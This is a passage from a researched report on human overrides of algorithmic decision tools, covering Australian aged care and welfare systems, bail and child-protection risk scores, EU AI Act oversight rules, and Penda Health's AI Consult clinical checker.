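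A third system shows that a legal power has no effect until someone builds it into the software. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework stops the payments of job seekers who fail to meet their obligations. A 2022 change in the law gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off a payment. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that nobody updated the largely automated system, which kept stopping payments for more than two years without officials exercising that discretion. According to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*, routine quality checks missed the problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) records that the head of the employment department told the Ombudsman about a potential problem in December 2024. If the aged care bill becomes law, the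 department responsible for aged care will have to change its software and instructions before assessors can use the new power.

| System | Human check that went missing | Who raised the problem | Time until correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | A Centrelink worker investigated before raising a debt | Taylor and other staff, recipients, a tribunal member | More than four years, from 2015 to November 2019 |
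| MiDAS | An employee examined the evidence before a finding of fraud | Claimants and their lawyers | About two years to end fully automated findings, and nine until a $20 million settlement in 2022 |
| Job seeker payments | An official used the discretion granted in 2022 before stopping a payment | The head of the department told the Ombudsman | More than two years |
| Integrated Assessment Tool | An assessor could change the classification | Assessors, older people, providers and senators | At least 14 months, if the new route opens in January 2027 |

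### Where the objections go

An override changes one person's result and leaves a record that a trained worker disagreed with the tool. Departments tend to focus on the individual result when they remove overrides. At the Senate hearing, officials could not say how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's result. If delegates had been free to change classifications and required to give a reason, the department could have counted the changes, sorted them by reason and seen whether they clustered around a particular illness or region.

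Without that record, the same disagreements appear later and in a worse form. Some become requests for review, which describe the case as the older person understands it, not as the clinician saw it. Others become examples collected by a lobby group or stories in the press. By then the person may have gone months without enough help.

Some disagreement with the algorithm is never recorded. HelloCare (2026) reported an account from a Facebook group for home care staff in which an assessor, who was also a delegate, described manipulating entries to get better results for clients. This is one person's account, but it resembles what the American child-welfare workers did with their scores. The practice is worse for oversight than an open override because the client gets more money while the data show the algorithm giving a sensible result to a person with greater needs. The department plans to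 refine the algorithm by monitoring its results, and adjusted entries could make those results look correct.

It also becomes unclear who is responsible. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* criticises the department for forbidding assessors to correct results and then blaming them when results are wrong. The department has a point if an assessor entered something incorrectly, but otherwise it is holding her responsible for a decision she could not make. That gives assessors good reason to protect themselves by filling in the form exactly as instructed, whatever they think of the outcome.

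The other cases support only part of this explanation. Taylor could not stop the debts, but her emails recorded her objections. Carney could even set debts aside, but Robodebt continued because nobody with authority over the scheme had to act on what either of them wrote. Polish caseworkers had an override but rarely used it, so having that power does not guarantee that workers will record their doubts. Removing an override takes away the easiest way to object, but keeping one does not help if workers avoid using it or managers ignore their objections.

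The complaints in Australia are also not a reliable measure of how useful the override was, because the ban took effect on the same day as a new Act, a new program and new co-payments. People who wrote to their senators may have been angry about a bill, a long wait or a low classification, and an assessor with an override could have changed only the classification. Judging whether her changes would have made classifications more accurate requires the evidence on overrides.

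### When a binding result is defensible

Some results should bind the front-line worker. Older people usually qualify for aged care by age, which a date of birth settles. An assessor who could waive the age limit for applicants she liked would make the system less fair without making its decisions better informed. But people aged 50 to 64 can qualify if they are homeless or at risk of homelessness, and the department had to add definitions of both to its manual. A computer can't work out from a date of birth whether a man sleeping on his brother's sofa is at risk of homelessness.

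The difference is whether the rule itself is the standard or only an estimate of something else. The law defines the age limit, so a correct calculation cannot give the wrong answer. A home care classification estimates need, so it can be wrong even when the software applies every rule correctly. If the department writes into the Rules that a given set of answers leads to level three, that result is lawful, but the person may still need more care than level three provides.

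Even an estimate may reasonably bind the worker if the stakes are low and the person affected can easily spot and reverse a mistake. If software wrongly rejects a claim for a bus fare, the claimant can see the missing amount and send in the ticket. The aged care tool lacks this protection. An 85-year-old cannot see how the regression equations used her answers, and she may not know what level of help a similar person receives. MiDAS was worse, because many claimants learned of the accusation only after the deadline to answer it had passed.

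The strongest case for a binding estimate is that human decisions are so inconsistent that even a flawed formula would treat people better. The Australian figures on level-four packages make this plausible. To establish it, the department would have had to give the same cases to the finished tool and to several experienced assessors, and find out which came closer to the care that people turned out to need. Taylor Fry suggested running the system for a time without consequences for funding, which would have been a good opportunity to make this comparison.

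A department that still wants the result to be binding can collect the information that overrides would have provided. The form could ask every delegate whether she agrees with the classification and, if not, why, though her answer would not change the result. This would take her perhaps a minute per case. Someone outside the team that runs the tool would need to read the answers and have the authority to change a rule. Otherwise the answers would have no effect, as happened with Taylor's emails.

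The planned route for exceptional circumstances could serve the same purpose if assessors can start it themselves. If only the older person can apply, it will be another appeal, available mainly to people who have the energy to pursue it or a relative who can. The assessor, who has spent up to three hours with the person and has seen hundreds of others, would still have no official way to object.

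## Setting override rules and checking whether overrides help

When practitioners can override a tool, they correct some of its errors and overturn some results that were right. Whether this helps depends on three numbers: the tool's error rate e, the share c of its errors that workers catch, and the share f of its correct results that they wrongly overturn. Per case, workers remove ec errors and add (1 − e)f new ones, so overrides reduce the total only when

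ec > (1 − e)f.

Suppose a tool decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong, so e is 10 percent. Workers wrongly overturn 5 percent of the 900 correct results, which adds 45 errors. If they catch 60 percent of the tool's errors, 40 remain and the total is 85, fewer than the tool's 100. If they are overloaded and catch only 20 percent, 80 remain and the total rises to 125. Overrides break even when these workers catch 45 percent of the tool's errors.

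A more accurate tool makes the condition harder to meet. If e falls to 4 percent, the tool makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases, and workers who still overturn 5 percent of its correct results add 48. Their overrides would increase the total number of errors even if they caught all 40 of the tool's. An agency that improves its tool therefore has to recheck its override rule.

For yes-or-no decisions, the condition is simpler: overrides reduce errors when more than half of them are right. In the example, 60 of 105 overrides are right when workers catch most errors, but only 20 of 65 are right when workers are overloaded. An agency can estimate this share by having experienced reviewers judge a sample of overridden cases without knowing which answer came from the tool. The sample excludes errors that nobody caught, so estimating c requires a different test, such as seeding errors. The more-than-half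 rule doesn't hold for decisions with more than two possible results, because an assessor can replace one wrong level of care with another.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If each error that workers catch would have done harm M, and each one they add does harm N, overrides are worthwhile when ecM exceeds (1 − e)fN. The overloaded workers catch 20 errors and add 45, so their overrides are still worthwhile if the errors they catch are more than 45 ÷ 20 = 2.25 times as harmful as the ones they add. That could happen if the tool's errors are mostly denials of help to people in danger and the workers' errors are mostly approvals for people who could manage without it. An agency should choose the weights M and N before it sees the results, because almost any override record looks good under some weights.

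### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

The most detailed evidence on f comes from bail hearings. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges who decided 37,855 cases in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received separate risk scores for missing a court date and for a new arrest, along with a recommendation to release or detain. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 12 percent of cases where the algorithm recommended release and 54 percent where it recommended detention.

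A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm will override it often without misjudging anyone. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they compared misconduct in that group with the misconduct expected among the 80 percent whom the algorithm scored as safest. Some people in the second group were in jail and could not miss a hearing, so nobody knew what they would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the judges all saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore measure how misconduct changed between stricter and more lenient judges, and extend the trend to estimate misconduct if everyone were released.

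They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done no worse by choosing their overrides at random. Random overrides catch errors and overturn correct results at the same rate (c equals f), so they do harm whenever the tool is right more than half the time.

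The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They resembled their colleagues in demographics, politics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

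Letting only the better judges override the algorithm would require identifying them, which Angelova and colleagues could not do reliably because their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise. The average judge had about 610 cases and overrode the algorithm in roughly 110. Even if someone knew which overrides were right, a judge's share of correct overrides would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. Most caseworkers will have fewer overrides than that, so an agency is likely to learn whether overrides help on average long before it learns which caseworkers' overrides do.

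These judges had unusually little to add to the algorithm's prediction. They generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The law also gave them a single aim, preventing misconduct, and misconduct was what the algorithm predicted. Practitioners who meet their clients, or who have to weigh several aims, are more likely to know something useful.

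Judges may also follow a recommendation partly because it protects them from blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to judges facing less blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended it. If so, judges risk more blame by overriding a recommendation than by following it, even when overriding is the better decision.

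### Child-protection workers and a faulty score

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of children at risk to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records about the family. The workers have information the tool lacks, because they have just spoken to the person making the report. If the predicted risk that the child will be removed from home is high enough, the software labels the case a mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

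A technical fault temporarily replaced some records with zeros, so some scores were wrong, though often only slightly. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what the scores should have been. Workers investigated 66 percent of all cases labelled mandatory and 57 percent of those labelled so by mistake. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the rest. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low then received services, compared with 15 percent of the others.

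Workers did not follow the scores blindly, but they still investigated most of the cases with a mistaken label. The figures also don't translate directly into c and f, since a worker could have a good reason not to investigate a correctly scored case, such as a recent investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could look at the original records and had learned the job before the tool arrived. Newer staff may do less well, as *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that less experienced hotline workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job without the scores.

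Correcting a case is also easier than finding the fault behind it. The tool displayed a score but not the records it used. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the records might have helped workers notice the zeros and the fault, but might instead have led them to trust the display and stop checking the records themselves.

In 2022 Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the Allegheny tool had made the decisions alone. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the work with better data that the county sent later. With the tool alone, the county would have investigated 67.9 percent of Black children and 50.0 percent of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2 and 43.1 percent, a gap of 7.1 points.

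In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it, but in the analysis of the new data, the workers were 2 points more accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think they can tell from the data which is better. An agency that estimates e, c and f from its own records could easily make the same mistake. The agency also has to decide what counts as an error. The tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home, but the workers were trying to answer a different question, and an investigation can itself lead to a removal.

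### Trials in which workers were free to disagree

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems because it compares what happened to the children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial involving 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that summarised past contact with child services. The software did not recommend a decision, and workers could ignore the score.

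Children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of hospital visits that may indicate abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant. For comparison, children placed in foster care during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations worse on the index than those who were not.

The teams investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without the score, and having it did not lead them to investigate more of the high-scoring children, so the improvement did not come from following the score. But the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards, so the teams had become better at choosing which children to investigate. Their notes may explain how, because teams with the score more often discussed custody, the other children in the family and what had changed since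 earlier reports. The gains were almost entirely in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together the family's history, which left them more attention for the new allegation.

The law did not allow the researchers to test whether the score would have done better alone, so they estimated this using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Workers with the score still did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result is stronger evidence that the workers' discretion did no harm than that it was essential.

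A second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), supports the same conclusion. The researchers randomised 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

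Workers in another Colorado county, Douglas, took much less notice of a similar score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of teams discussing 207 reports, some with access to the score. The teams looked at it after reaching an initial decision, and it changed that decision only twice. When the score matched their decision, nobody questioned it. They dismissed scores in the middle of the range as uninformative; one worker said of a 12, "I don't know what that means." When the score conflicted with their decision, they looked for reasons it might be wrong.

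Some of those reasons were good. The tool did not use the current report, so it could not account for a child having just been injured. Others were guesses. Workers had received three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the materials, and some expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool did not use criminal records. A team that can always think of a reason to disagree will catch many of the tool's errors but also overturn many correct results.

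### When a person adds something

These results are less contradictory than they look, because the bail judges mostly read the same report that the algorithm's scores came from, while the child-protection teams had a new allegation that their tool had not used. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found a related pattern. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

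People working with an AI tool usually did better than people working alone. A vendor can therefore truthfully report that caseworkers made fewer mistakes with its tool, even if the tool would have made fewer still without their overrides. To judge an override rule, an agency needs to compare the joint results with those of the tool alone.

Asking workers how they use a tool is not enough to establish how they actually use it. Thea Snow interviewed street-level bureaucrats for *From satisficing to artificing* (2021). Most said they combined algorithmic advice with their own judgment, some said they ignored it and few said they deferred to it. The interviews help explain why people reject a tool, for example because they don't understand it or see no value in it. But a worker who defers out of habit may not realise it, and people may overstate how often they combine advice with judgment because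 it sounds better than ignoring the advice or deferring to it.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that override rights can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he reviewed 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, fourteen emphasised human discretion and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". The documents rarely cited evidence that people could provide this oversight. Most of the research he reviewed suggested that people cannot reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong and often make decisions worse by overriding it.

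Second, he argues that these policies legitimise bad tools. An agency can answer any complaint about errors or bias by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, so the tool gets less scrutiny than it would if it acted alone. Austria's employment service, for example, promoted its algorithm as objective and precise, then defended it against criticism by calling it merely a "second opinion".

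Override rights also shift blame onto the person who could have used them. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigation and said facial recognition had not failed. The chief had also admitted the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective had done poor work, but the department's leaders chose to give detectives such a tool.

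Green concludes that if an algorithm needs many overrides to be safe, the agency should improve it or stop using it. If the algorithm leaves out a factor essential to the decision, the agency should add that factor or stop using the algorithm. He proposes that agencies justify each tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

The Colorado trial is a good answer to part of this, because it showed that a tool unfit to decide a case can still help the person who does. The tool left out the current allegation, which is essential, because the county did not send the text of reports to the state servers that calculated the scores. Green's rule implies that the county should have dropped the tool, but children came to less harm when teams could see the score.

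Researchers have also responded by setting a higher standard for oversight. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge the concern about legitimising imperfect systems and ask what would make oversight effective. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a framework in which effective oversight must reduce both the risks from the AI and the risks people introduce by intervening. In the formula, this means counting f as well as c.

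But neither answer helps an agency that has never checked. The two trials that found benefits are the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce before they rely on a tool, and most of the policies he reviewed did not require it. If c and f are unknown, the right to override a tool is not a reason to trust it. Removing the right is not a solution either, as the dispute over the Australian aged care tool showed.

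### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

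The high-risk categories include AI that helps decide who gets public benefits, who is admitted to a school and how a pupil's work is graded. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as those above, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

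The Act goes further than many of the policies Green reviewed, because it covers power, knowledge and support as well as a person's presence. But Article 14 doesn't require an agency to show that its workers' overrides remove more errors than they add. Some of the abilities it lists may not help much. Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine, and others in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. An agency could follow Article 14 carefully and its workers' overrides could still be as poor as most of the bail judges' overrides.

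### Comparing override rules

An agency can influence c and f through its override rule. Green listed written justifications and supervisor approval among the measures that researchers still needed to evaluate. There is still little direct evidence comparing override rules, so the effects in the table are mostly predictions.

| Rule | Extra work | Likely effect on c | Likely effect on f |
|---|---|---|---|
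| Free override | None | Depends on the worker's time, skill and information | Can be high, as with the bail judges |
| Written reason for each override | A few minutes per override | Falls, especially when workers are busy | Falls |
| Written reason for every decision | A few minutes per case | Rises if workers look again at the evidence, falls if they run out of time | Falls if a weak reason makes the worker think again |
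| Second reviewer for each override | Another person's time per override | Falls, because the reviewer rejects some good overrides | Falls, perhaps a lot if the reviewer is good |
| Maximum number of overrides | Almost none | Falls once workers start saving overrides | Falls if workers give up their weakest overrides first |
| Minimum number of overrides | Almost none | May rise | Rises, steeply if the tool is accurate |

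A rule that makes overrides harder improves the balance between good and bad ones only if it discourages a larger share of bad overrides than of good ones. Suppose a rule discourages half of each. Both c and f halve, so both sides of the condition halve, and overrides that did harm still do harm. In the first example, the overloaded workers' total would fall from 125 errors to 112.5, which is still worse than leaving the tool alone. The total for the workers who caught 60 percent would rise from 85 errors to 92.5.

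Written reasons could do this if the form asks which fact the tool did not have, or which of its inputs is wrong. The better bail judges stood out for using relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. A supervisor can check a reason like "The family already has an open case." A blank box would also accept "The score is probably high because of the alcohol," which is a guess about the algorithm, of the kind the Douglas County teams often made.

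Asking for reasons only when workers disagree makes agreement the easier choice. Asking for a reason either way removes that incentive, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people who expect to answer for their decisions show less automation bias. But at two minutes each, reasons for 1,000 decisions take about 33 hours, while reasons for 105 overrides take three and a half. An overloaded service would take those hours from catching errors. A quicker option is to require a reason for every override and for a random tenth of the agreements, without telling workers in advance which cases will need one. This adds about three hours to the time spent on overrides, and workers still have to be ready to explain any decision.

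A second reviewer helps most when the first worker is fairly good. If the reviewer approves 90 percent of correct overrides and half of the wrong ones, total errors fall from 85 to 68.5 for workers who catch 60 percent of errors. For the overloaded workers, total errors fall from 125 to 104.5, so the agency pays for two people and still does slightly worse than with the tool alone. The reviewer sees only the cases that someone wanted to change, so they cannot catch errors that the first worker missed.

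Reviewers may also defer to the tool. One Douglas County team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision "because of the score". In the bail system, officers who prepared the reports needed a supervisor's approval before recommending an override, and nearly all the overrides they recommended were towards detention. The AI Act has a stricter review rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because a second person who knows the first one's answer may simply agree.

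Limits on the number of overrides are easy to enforce but hard to set well, because a limit that suits one service may be far too tight for another. In the model by Pokharel and colleagues, the default gives each free place to the neediest household. If need is unrelated to who would benefit most, the default has a one-in-two chance of picking the household that would gain most when two are waiting, but only a one-in-five chance when five are. The same limit would therefore block many more good overrides in a service with five households waiting than in one with two.

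Setting a minimum override rate is worse. Green notes that guidance from European and British regulators treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often, which pressures agencies to get workers to disagree more. Suppose a tool gets 20 cases in 1,000 wrong and the agency expects workers to override at least 50. Even if they catch all 20 errors, at least 30 of their overrides will be wrong. A low override rate is a good reason to check whether workers are looking at the cases, but not to demand more overrides.

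An agency can set different override rules for different cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching the level of human control to the stakes, because people who must approve everything start to rubber-stamp when there are too many cases. Allegheny County similarly requires a supervisor's approval only for decisions not to act on the highest-risk cases.

Even a rule for the highest-risk cases may be unnecessary. Grimon and Mills looked at children with the top score of 20 whom teams had chosen not to investigate. When teams couldn't see the score, these children went on to suffer more harm than average, by almost 0.6 standard deviations. When teams could see it, the difference was only 0.1. A rule forcing teams to investigate every child with a score of 20 would have looked sensible before the trial, but once teams could see the score, it would have prevented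 little further harm and taken investigators away from other families.

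## Choosing when the practitioner sees the AI's advice

When workers see a tool's answer affects how many of its errors they catch. Child-protection teams in Douglas County rarely changed their minds after looking at the risk score. They might have followed it more often if they had seen it before deciding. Changing the order of the steps is also fairly easy, because it doesn't require a better tool or a new override rule.

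### Four arrangements

Many tools show their advice first, so a caseworker opens a file and finds a recommendation at the top. This saves time, but she then reads the rest of the file with that answer in mind, which psychologists call anchoring. Automation bias becomes more likely because she never forms her own view to compare with the tool's.

A tool can instead give advice only when the worker asks for it. She has to think about the case at least long enough to realise she is unsure. She is less likely to accept bad advice out of habit, but she won't ask for help with a mistake she hasn't noticed.

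Software can also check a decision after the worker has written it down. She has already used her own judgment by then, and the check covers mistakes she would never have asked about. But she may have to redo work or take back something she has told the client.

Finally, an organisation can let the AI handle some cases alone and leave the rest to people. Workers don't see the AI's cases, so they can't defer to it, but they also can't correct it. The organisation also loses whatever a worker would have learned from meeting the clients in those cases.

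A second opinion is most useful when the first has not influenced it. Suppose a caseworker and a tool each miss one in five children in danger, and their misses are unrelated. If they assess each case separately and either can flag a child, they will together miss only one in 25, compared with one in five if the caseworker simply accepts the tool's answer. The real gain would be smaller, because a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Two assessors also raise more false alarms.

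Even experts find it hard to ignore advice they have already seen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main test were wrong, far more than in normal use, so the experiment shows that bad advice can mislead radiologists but not how often it does so at work.

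### Experiments on deciding first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether making people think before they saw the advice would help. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

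When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 64 percent of people's answers followed its suggestion if they saw it immediately, compared with 48 percent in the designs that held it back. Holding the suggestion back raised correct answers on these questions from 8 to 27 percent. People without any AI got 49 percent right, so holding it back recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's advice. The researchers found no significant differences between deciding first, clicking and waiting.

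Across all the questions, though, people picked the right ingredient about equally often, 57 percent of the time when the design held back the advice and 56 percent when it did not. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that accuracy on the other three-quarters was about

(0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.67 with the advice held back, and

(0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.72 with the advice shown immediately.

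People who had to think first apparently caught more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its correct answers, so both c and f in the override formula rose. They also found the system more complex, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, which is a concern for a service whose staff are already tired.

A newer trial with doctors found no advantage in deciding first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports on 70 American doctors who diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 that critiqued their reasoning. Doctors scored 85 percent when they saw the AI's answer first, 82 percent when they answered first and then revised, and 75 percent before seeing any AI output. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which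 matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

The AI alone did about as well as the doctors who used it, so deferring to it did little harm to their performance. The simulated AI in the meal experiment was wrong a quarter of the time, and deferring to it did much more harm. The doctors' cases were also complete written summaries, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to find out the facts and may know something the AI does not.

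Everett and colleagues found that the doctor's answer can anchor the AI too. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. The researchers had told the AI to disregard the doctor's answer, but it did not always do so. A safer design would send the AI only the facts of the case and compare the two answers afterwards.

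Deciding before seeing the AI's advice also takes longer. Among doctors who followed the instructions, it added an average of 92 seconds per case, or about 15 percent, which would come to 46 minutes a day for a clinician with 30 patients. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that when people were under time pressure, showing them the advice first became significantly faster than showing it afterwards. Workers may therefore find it hardest to follow a rule that they must decide first when they are busiest.

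Another risk is that people become attached to their first answer. In a puzzle experiment with 27 participants, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined cases where the person and the AI disagreed. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42 percent, even after the analysis accounted for which of them was right. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice may therefore help a worker keep a correct answer or a wrong one she is sure of.

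### AI Consult at Penda Health

Asking workers to decide before seeing the AI's advice adds less work when they have to write down their decisions anyway. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, clinical officers type up each visit in an electronic record. They have three years of training and a year of supervised practice, and they treat patients of every age, often with no specialist to consult.

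*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built a tool called AI Consult to check this work. In the first version, which began in February 2024, the clinician clicked a button, chose what she wanted feedback on and received comments from a language model. Penda's staff reviewed 100 of these comments and rated 85 good or outstanding and none unsafe.

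Clinicians used the button in only about 60 percent of visits, though that was still about twice as often as tutors used Tutor CoPilot. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), uptake was limited because clinicians had to interrupt the consultation to ask for help. Penda also found many cases in which clinicians did not act on correct and useful advice.

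In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that runs in the background. When the clinician moves from one part of the record to the next, the software sends her notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. If the model finds no problem, a green tick appears. A yellow bell indicates a moderate concern, which she can open or ignore. A red result appears as a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before continuing, but she can still keep her original decision.

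In one case that OpenAI describes, the clinician had diagnosed tonsillitis, but a blood test already in the record also showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red blood cells, which suggest anaemia. Someone thinking about a sore throat could easily overlook those results. AI Consult pointed them out, and the clinician added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

The software checks each step before the clinician finishes the next one, so her later decisions are not fully independent of it. This influence can be useful. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert advised her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She still had to examine him to find the evidence, and when she listened, she heard a sign of a heart defect, which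 a specialist confirmed.

### Choosing when to interrupt

Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. When the check ran too early, it flagged omissions that the clinician was about to fill in. Penda decided to run it when the clinician moves out of a completed field, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines.

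Testing also revealed a fault that caused repeated alerts. If a red alert about an earlier step appeared while a clinician was typing, the software treated her click to dismiss it as a sign that she had finished the current step. It then checked her unfinished notes and often produced another red alert. Penda stopped these clicks from triggering a check. Later, staff observing clinicians found that responses had become too slow to be useful, and engineers reduced the average wait to under three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda coached them to type during the visit.

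The threshold for a red alert was just as important. If it is too low, clinicians see so many warnings that they begin to ignore them, a problem called alert fatigue. Penda kept red alerts for missing vital signs such as temperature, because a diagnosis depends on them. But early versions also produced red alerts for missing details of a patient's history that Penda's clinicians did not normally record. These alerts were medically reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the visits too much, so Penda raised the threshold. It also stopped the software from prompting clinicians for children's blood pressure, which its clinics do not routinely measure.

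Sánchez cites an evaluation of an American tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Only 12 percent of the tool's alerts were correct, and it missed two-thirds of the cases. A nurse who dismissed every alert would have been right about seven times in eight, so ignoring them would not have been a sign of laziness.

Designers can estimate how often a tool will interrupt practitioners before they turn its alerts on. Penda ran AI Consult in "shadow mode" for clinicians who did not have access to it, recording the alerts they would have received. At the start of the 2025 study, about 45 percent of visits with clinicians who had access produced a red result on the first check of at least one part of the record. At that rate, a clinician who saw 30 patients a day would get red alerts in 13 or 14 visits. That is a lot of alerts even if most are correct, and some clinicians still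 complained of alert fatigue.

Penda added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear. The tick saves time, but it may also lead them to stop looking for errors. The colours were informative, but green did not guarantee that the decision was right. When physicians later reviewed the records, they found diagnostic errors in 21 percent of visits where the final diagnosis check was green and 46 percent where it was red. They found treatment errors in 34 percent of visits where the final treatment check was green and 68 percent where it was red.

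A missing warning can make people less careful than they would be without the tool. In a study Sánchez describes, ten British mammogram readers typically found 71 percent of a set of cancers without AI, but 39 percent with an AI that had missed those cancers. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but it is a reason for designers to word a green result as "no problem found in these notes" and avoid anything that sounds like approval.

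### The 2025 study of 39,849 visits

Penda gave the background version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and Korom and colleagues compared the two groups across 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 records without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

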